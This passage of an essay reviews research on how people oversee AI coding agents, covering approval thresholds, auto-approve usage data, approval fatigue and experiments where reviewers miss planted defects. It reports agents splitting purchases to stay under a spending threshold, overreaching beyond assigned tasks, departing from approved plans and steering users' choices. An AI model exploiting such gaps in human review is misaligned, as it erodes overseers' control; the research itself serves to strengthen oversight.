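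The pattern was strongest where machines went from analyzing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and so can take over when they have to.

This is weaker evidence for a step than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on two results. A rank correlation also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so small declines would give the same figure as large ones if they were equally consistent.

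Even if the step is real, it would separate a coding agent that explains a bug from one that proposes a fix. All four settings in the table are past that point, including line completion, because the system suggests what to write. But few people would say that a programmer delegates by accepting a line completion.

Other research points to a difference at a higher degree of automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which 12 professional pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer also made that decision. Pilots responded faster in the separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision. This suggests that keeping one decision can help a person stay engaged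 with other work, but the study was small and needs repeating.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to expert work at all. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and those four gave little support for it. Their own evidence comes from simulators of nuclear control rooms:

- In a 2002 experiment with mostly engineers, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. They had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure.
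- In a second experiment that year, with licensed operators, awareness rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.
- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers picked out 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of events, and had experts examine them. They concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

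Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed operators had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the automated procedures kept working, and a working aid wouldn't be expected to make a valve failure harder to handle. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

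The objection about the valve is the strongest, because a person who has delegated a task mainly needs to know what happens when the delegate goes wrong. The nuclear experiments offer little on that question, but they do show that results from students on short tasks may not carry over to trained crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, still presents the trade-off as clearer than its own proponents do. None of these experiments involved AI agents. For now, the evidence gives a reason to be careful when a machine starts choosing actions, but it doesn't establish a natural border there.

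### Why rules still need thresholds

A rule has to produce a decision even if the thing it regulates varies by degree. For example, an agent either stops for approval or carries on. A driver at 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a police officer still needs a speed limit to know whom to stop.

A simple calculation can turn a continuous risk into a threshold for approval. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *r* the chance that a person would catch the mistake if asked, *h* the harm it would do, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

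p × r × h > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a person catches half of the mistakes, and each request costs $1 of the person's time. The agent should then ask before any action that could do more than $2,000 of harm, since 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $1. Nothing special happens at $2,000, which is only the point where the expected savings from asking equal the cost, and the threshold moves when either changes. If a tired person catches only one mistake in ten, it rises to $10,000, because each request prevents less harm on average. A designer might do better to restore the person's attention than to accept the higher threshold.

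Liability rules need thresholds for a similar reason. Before a court can divide damages by percentage, it has to decide whether someone owes anything. People also need to know their legal position in advance. A programmer about to go to bed can check whether the agent has permission to publish more easily than whether it has "substantial autonomy". A good threshold is therefore something both sides can check, such as a permission, a sum of money or a number of files, even if it only roughly follows the quantity that matters. Some laws use levels of driving automation in this way, although Jamieson and Skraaning question how well regulators can rely on a scale that leaves out automatic emergency braking.

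Agents can also get around thresholds. An agent that must ask before it spends more than $100 can place three orders of $90, and it may do so without intending to avoid the rule, just because three small orders complete the task. A daily limit on total spending would catch this. A designer can also make the change at the threshold less abrupt by having the agent record small purchases, delay larger ones and ask about the largest.

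On the degrees view, different rules can put the threshold in different places. A company might require approval for any payment above $2,000, while a court might find that an employee had handed over control at a much lower sum. For a payment between those amounts, the employee would be operating the agent under the company's rule and delegating to it under the court's. These results don't contradict each other, just as a 17-year-old can be old enough to drive but too young to vote.

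## How users move from operating to delegating

One programmer switches on auto-approve after a month of reading an agent's work and finding little wrong with it. Another clicks "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon to get rid of an interruption, then forgets about the setting. Both have gone from operating the agent to delegating to it, but only the first decided how far to trust it. Usage records look much the same in both cases, so it is easier to count how many people delegate than to find out why.

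### Nearly a million tool calls

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API, through which other companies run agents on Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. But Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong together, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and judged each one separately.

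Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Few people would leave their desk for 45 seconds, so the user is usually close enough to watch a typical turn, but they may not be watching, especially if they have several agents running at once.

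The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that this contributed to the growth along with better models. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

More experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

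On the API, people were less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

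Claude Code also left some decisions to users. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval for an action in 11%. A user on auto-approve may therefore still make some of the important choices if the agent asks at the right moments, though Anthropic warns that it may not.

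### How far the numbers go

These findings cover one company's customers, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls. Claude itself assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying data. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

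Judging calls one at a time makes the 0.8% hard to interpret. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of jobs with an irreversible call is probably lower, but it's impossible to tell how much lower from single calls.

The comparison between new and experienced users has a different weakness. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users who had always wanted it but took a while to change the setting.

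Later figures confirm the growth in delegation but not the pattern of interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. In February 2026, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept in under 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 50% in recent months.

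Developers in this dataset interrupted only 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most of their steering. On the attention view, they had delegated whatever took effect during the turn. On the reversibility view, they often kept control because they could still throw the code away, and they discarded or rewrote much of it.

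Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The two studies cover different users, months and mixes of agents, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that agents have changed.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Now that auto mode is the default on most individual and team plans, a new user can start out delegating without changing any setting, so a further rise in sessions without permission prompts would be weak evidence that more people had chosen to delegate.

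### The person or the task

In a study by Dizon and colleagues, the 50 students who had an AI assistant did not clearly use it less for riskier tasks. The researchers had expected them to, and people who decided case by case what to delegate presumably would. The researchers treated reading and creating records as low-risk, and updating and deleting them as riskier. The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for reading, 0.35 for creating, 0.25 for updating and 0.39 for deleting, and chance could explain these differences. Use varied far more between students than between types of task, and even an instruction to rely on the assistant as much as possible raised average use only modestly.

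Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive. A count of messages can't show whether a student worded a deletion request more carefully than a search request. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, in an application the researchers had built for the study, where deleting the wrong post probably had no consequences. The researchers suspect that a stable tendency to trust machines explains the differences between students, but they did not measure trust.

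Professional developers show a similar pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 people who use coding agents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much autonomy they gave the agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Developers gave agents the most autonomy in testing, though 12% still supervised them closely, and the least in planning, though 13% let them work independently.

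That leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of it is noise, but some may come from developers who distinguish between tasks and disagree about which ones to hand over. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite. The activities would then look alike on average, even though each developer distinguished between them.

The task matters more when a study covers more varied tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers tasks from booking travel to coping with distress, whereas the students used one application and the developers worked in one field. Its 289 US participants each rated how much of the task an AI should do in nine imagined scenarios, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

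People in that study who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less, although this effect was much smaller. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Worry about fulfillment is a reason to keep doing a task even if an agent would do it perfectly. Similar reasons apply at work, where 51% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

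Many participants also said they wanted the agent to do the work while they made the final decision. One would let it find a time for an appointment but not confirm it. The researchers call this *bounded autonomy*. Yet participants explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable written answers. Some people may assume the final decision is theirs and not ask for it, which is risky with an agent that follows instructions as written.

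In the study, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, even after the researchers controlled for trust. This fits drift, because using an agent may gradually make people willing to hand over more. But people who like automation are also likely to try it first, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

### When the builder decides

Inside organizations, the people who build an agent often decide how much users can delegate to it before anyone uses it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their system ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

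Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict checks. Teams said they limited autonomy because they could not otherwise make their agents reliable enough.

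These are clearly decisions, since somebody chose the limit and could give a reason for it. They date from 2025, and teams with newer models may have raised their limits since. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

Ordinary use of a coding agent is closer to these limits than one might expect. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. But a company's agent may have to stop after the tenth step whatever its user wants, while a Claude Code user can let the agent continue without asking anybody.

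### Better oversight, or less of it

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a sign that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. In this view, approving a hundred harmless commands wastes attention that a person will need for the one that matters, so they do better to watch the whole task and step in when necessary. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Someone who stops approving each action may be relying more on these other methods.

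The 400,000 sessions offer some evidence that handing over more work doesn't simply mean caring less about it. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which seems a sensible division. Prompts from users the classifier rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, against five for novices. Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success 28–33% of the time, against 15% for novices, whereas caring less would be expected to lower the success rate.

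But expertise here means knowing the subject, not having long experience with the agent, so an accountant on their first day with Claude Code can count as an expert. The 70% figure may also overstate users' control, because people can adopt a plan that the agent steered them toward. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 86% of professional analysts' choices matched the option that their agent was randomly assigned to favor.

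The other reading is that convenience has weakened oversight. Anthropic itself has blamed some approvals given without close review on approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. The survey by Wu and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because it asked the same people about autonomy and about checking. Developers who delegated more neither looked harder at the requests they still received nor used more safeguards, though we might expect one or the other if they were supervising in a better way. In 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a reliable link.

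These are self-reports, and some of those approvals may have needed only a glance. 57% of the developers also said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the method Anthropic describes. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt that people who relax one check usually strengthen another.

The main evidence that experienced users stay alert is that they interrupt 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the move to auto-approve explained the whole rise, and turns were spread evenly over sessions. New users use auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, so people would have to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of other turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else has probably changed too, such as the difficulty of the work.

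Longer turns could partly explain this, since they leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns were longer by the same ratio as experts' (12 actions to five), interruptions would have fallen from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 actions, even as they rose per turn. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the number of actions per turn by experience, but it shows that users could be interrupting more often per turn while watching each action less.

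People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In the February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to go on alone. More interruptions aren't always better, either. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

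Experienced users seem to supervise differently, but it is still unclear whether they supervise better. The lack of compensating checks in the developer survey is a reason not to assume they do.

### Data that would separate the two

A better study would follow the same people from their first session onward, so that the results don't depend on which users stay. It would count interruptions per action, record whether each came before or after the action took effect, and compare tasks of similar difficulty. It would still miss mistakes that users never noticed. To find out how often that happens, researchers could plant the same wrong but harmless action in the sessions of new and experienced users who had agreed to take part. If experience brings better oversight, experienced users should stop at least as many of these actions in time as new users do, even on auto-approve.

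Knowing when people turn auto-approve off would also help. A programmer who uses it on a scratch copy but turns it off before touching a live database is deciding each time. One who leaves it on for both has either judged the risk acceptable or stopped thinking about it, and researchers might learn which by asking a short question as the programmer starts on the live database.

Another test became possible in August 2026, when Anthropic moved users who had never chosen a setting from approving each action to auto mode. If people generally weigh how much to hand over, a fair number should switch back for high-stakes work such as changes to live systems, which Anthropic still recommends they review themselves. If almost nobody does, that would suggest people drift into delegating, although some may have good reason to trust auto mode's classifier.

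Outsiders can't easily run these comparisons, because a few companies hold most of the records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregate results. That arrangement could probably be used to measure interruptions per action by level of experience. Studying responses to the planted mistakes would also require users' consent and a company willing to let an outsider test its product.

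## Whether approving and watching catch errors

Researchers have tested, mostly in experiments, whether people approving or reviewing an agent's work catch planted mistakes. The results bear on whether someone who approves every step is still operating the agent. An approval gate gives that person enough time to stop a bad action, so on the attention view the answer depends on whether they would recognize one.

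### Lessons from older machines

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and people keep a skill by using it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the central irony is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. A programmer who has left all database work to an agent for two years may no longer be a good judge of the agent's database code.

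The *out-of-the-loop problem* can appear within an hour, without any loss of skill. Someone who only watches takes in information passively and loses track of what is happening, so they are slow to diagnose a fault or take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995, and the meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues later found a similar tendency across many experiments. A programmer who glances at an agent's fortieth edit may understand every line but not know why the agent abandoned its first approach.

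*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. It can also make people overlook a problem because no alarm went off. Even skilled people who have followed the work closely can have this bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, although tests can catch only the kinds of mistakes they check for.

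### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested that habit in an experiment that gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who had argued for delegation in the 1997 debate. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check. Participants could read, edit and run the code before handing it in, and the instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

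Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check. But in 23 of these they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. In five of these they didn't realize what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

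Most participants were therefore willing to check, but many didn't know what to check for. Knowing Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed more silent defects in the second half of the experiment (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. A recent failure may also have made them more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. If it holds up, even one success by an agent can be enough to make its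 user less alert.

The 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose, so it isn't a general success rate for human review. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The agent's code was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which probably made participants more suspicious than usual.

### A better view of the agent's steps

One possible remedy is to give people a clearer record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and records its actions in text and screenshots.

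In the first study, participants used the agent with its ordinary record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

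The second study tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process, such as looking up the price on the museum's own website, and still read the price for the wrong day.

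For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants got 37 of 48 decisions right (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one.

The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and the small gain came entirely from correct answers they no longer rejected. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

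The design of the display may explain this. The researchers wrote its notes by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks made people more confident. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives a good reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

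### What an approval screen should contain

Approving an action before it happens is harder in one respect, because the request may not show what the action will do. A prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses.

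Earlier steps may also make an action dangerous to approve. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four approval screens. Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

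| Contents of the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

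Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The condition in the last row adds no new facts, only a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Reviewers who saw such a sentence approved fewer unsafe requests than those who had the log, but the difference could be due to chance. It was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

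Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. In ordinary work, nearly every request is harmless. If people reviewed as they did in the experiment, checking 1,000 requests with the best screen would take about nine hours. If one of those requests were unsafe, the reviewer would have a 76% chance of stopping it and would also refuse about 142 harmless ones. If one request in 20 were unsafe, the reviewer would need only about 11 minutes to have the same chance of stopping one. A detailed screen is therefore worth the time it takes mainly for the kinds of action that are most likely to go wrong or would do the most harm.

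An approval that looks like a mistake may also be deliberate. In the simulated day from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who decided on every action, none of whom worked in software, blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Thirty of them allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed it to post publicly that they were traveling. They seem to have judged actions by whether they would like the result, not by whether the task called for them. In such cases, the person's approval extends the agent's scope with their consent.

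### The 93% figure

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company blames approval fatigue and may well be right, but an acceptance rate can't show that fatigue is the cause.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and 10 of those requests are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless ones because they would rather do the work another way. A careless user approves all 10 and refuses 70 harmless ones for no good reason. Both users accept 93% of the requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, we should expect a high acceptance rate even from someone who reads every one.

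Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Still, 13.6% is so low that many testers must have approved the command without reading or understanding it.

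The testers got worse over time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. But they missed about 83% even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, and shorter sessions would not have made most of them good reviewers.

Records from real projects are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. They approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient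 overall.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because they would expect reviewers acting on trust alone to keep inspecting as closely as before. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the period. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved.

### A reviewer who tires

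If reviewers tire, asking them to review more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) modeled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan had labeled too risky to run without approval. A program called a guard scores each action's risk, sends actions above a threshold to a human reviewer, and lets the rest run automatically.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one at review number *n* is

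r(n) = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
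| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 might face a queue of 80 dangerous actions. If the guard puts one harmless request at the front, every dangerous action moves back one place. The harmless request uses up a review that would have been certain to catch a dangerous action, and the last dangerous action gets a review that works one time in five. On average, the reviewer catches 0.8 fewer dangerous actions.

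Turan acknowledges that the result comes from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, that every request is equally tiring and that the reviewer never takes a break. Two-thirds of the sample is dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, which makes 64% a poor target.

Fatigue alone isn't enough to make safety peak below full review, either. If the guard chose at random which actions to send to the reviewer, sending a larger share would always be safer, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an unreviewed action is never caught. Safety peaks below full review only if the guard can tell, better than chance, which actions the reviewer can safely skip.

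Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how much fatigue might matter in practice. If the chance of catching a dangerous command falls from 17% to 5%, one needless request at the front of a long queue reduces the expected number of catches by at most 0.12, instead of 0.8. Removing needless requests would still help, but the reviewer would start with a 17% chance of catching a dangerous command, not the 100% used in the model.

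People who get fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every request. The comparison is uneven, because anyone who had set a "never" rule no longer saw the matching prompts. The model also leaves out what a reviewer learns from routine requests. Someone who sees only three actions a day may be rested but know little about what the agent has been doing.

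### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following the agent's plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. This tires them in the short run, and over time they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success when training later models, hasty approvals could also train those models to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

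Anthropic concludes from its February study that a person can oversee an agent without approving every action, but must be able to monitor it and step in. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic as saying that rules requiring approval for everything "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues want a prompt for every action, and Mitchell and colleagues propose to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. The two sides disagree about what happens to a person who no longer approves each step. Anthropic points out that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones do. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose the awareness and skill they need to interrupt well.

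The experiments suggest that whether approving and watching catch errors depends on how visible the errors are. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues dealt well with code that failed its check, so letting users step in may be enough protection against such failures. But the ability to intervene doesn't help users who see no reason to use it, and participants missed most of the silent defects even though nothing prevented them from intervening.

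The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is thinner. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write or to make single judgments, and none of the experiments above lasted long enough to detect a loss of skill. If using agents quickly ruined people's judgment, we might expect frequent users to catch fewer defects. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such link, but their study had 36 participants, who rated their own experience, so it could easily have missed one.

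Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a longer plan is under way. They also consider the objection that better displays will solve the problem, and reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this second reply.

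### Approvals worth requiring

This evidence gives little support to a rule that a person must approve every action. The person spends hours on harmless requests and may still let most of the harmful ones through. In the earlier example of when to ask, a reviewer who caught half of the mistakes had to see any action that could do more than $2,000 of harm. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about $7,400. At 5%, the testers' rate late in a session, it rises to $20,000.

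The evidence better supports requiring approval for a small number of consequential actions, on a screen that shows the user's original limits, the exact action and the earlier steps that bear on it. The reviewer also needs a way to check the action without relying on the agent's account. For code, the reviewer could write down one thing that might be wrong and test for it before looking at the agent's own tests. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Nobody has yet shown that this works for approving agents' actions, but it addresses the failure that Dissanayake and colleagues observed most often, checking without a clear idea of what to look for.

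Approving a plan can replace many small approvals. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* presents Claude Code's plan mode as a solution to approval prompts that people start to ignore, because the user can review and edit the whole plan before anything happens. But people can also approve plans carelessly. Of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. One of them would have saved 30 minutes during a release by reading a section they had skipped.

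Felder and colleagues then built a tool that divides a plan into parts, shows the agent's assumptions and lets the developer comment on each one. In a comparison with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers felt more in control with the tool, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer, which is probably worthwhile for a large task but not for a two-line fix.

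But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 coding-agent runs in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. So even after someone approves a plan to "tidy the database", the agent should ask for separate approval before deleting a table.

Any organization that relies on approvals should measure how many bad requests its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors for this purpose, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge individual staff. The planted requests should be harmless if approved, and some should look routine, since an obviously destructive command tests only whether people are reading. If reviewers keep missing the planted requests, the organization should assume it has delegated those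 actions to the agent and protect itself with something other than a person's approval, such as a delay or a narrower credential.

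## Who is responsible for what an agent does

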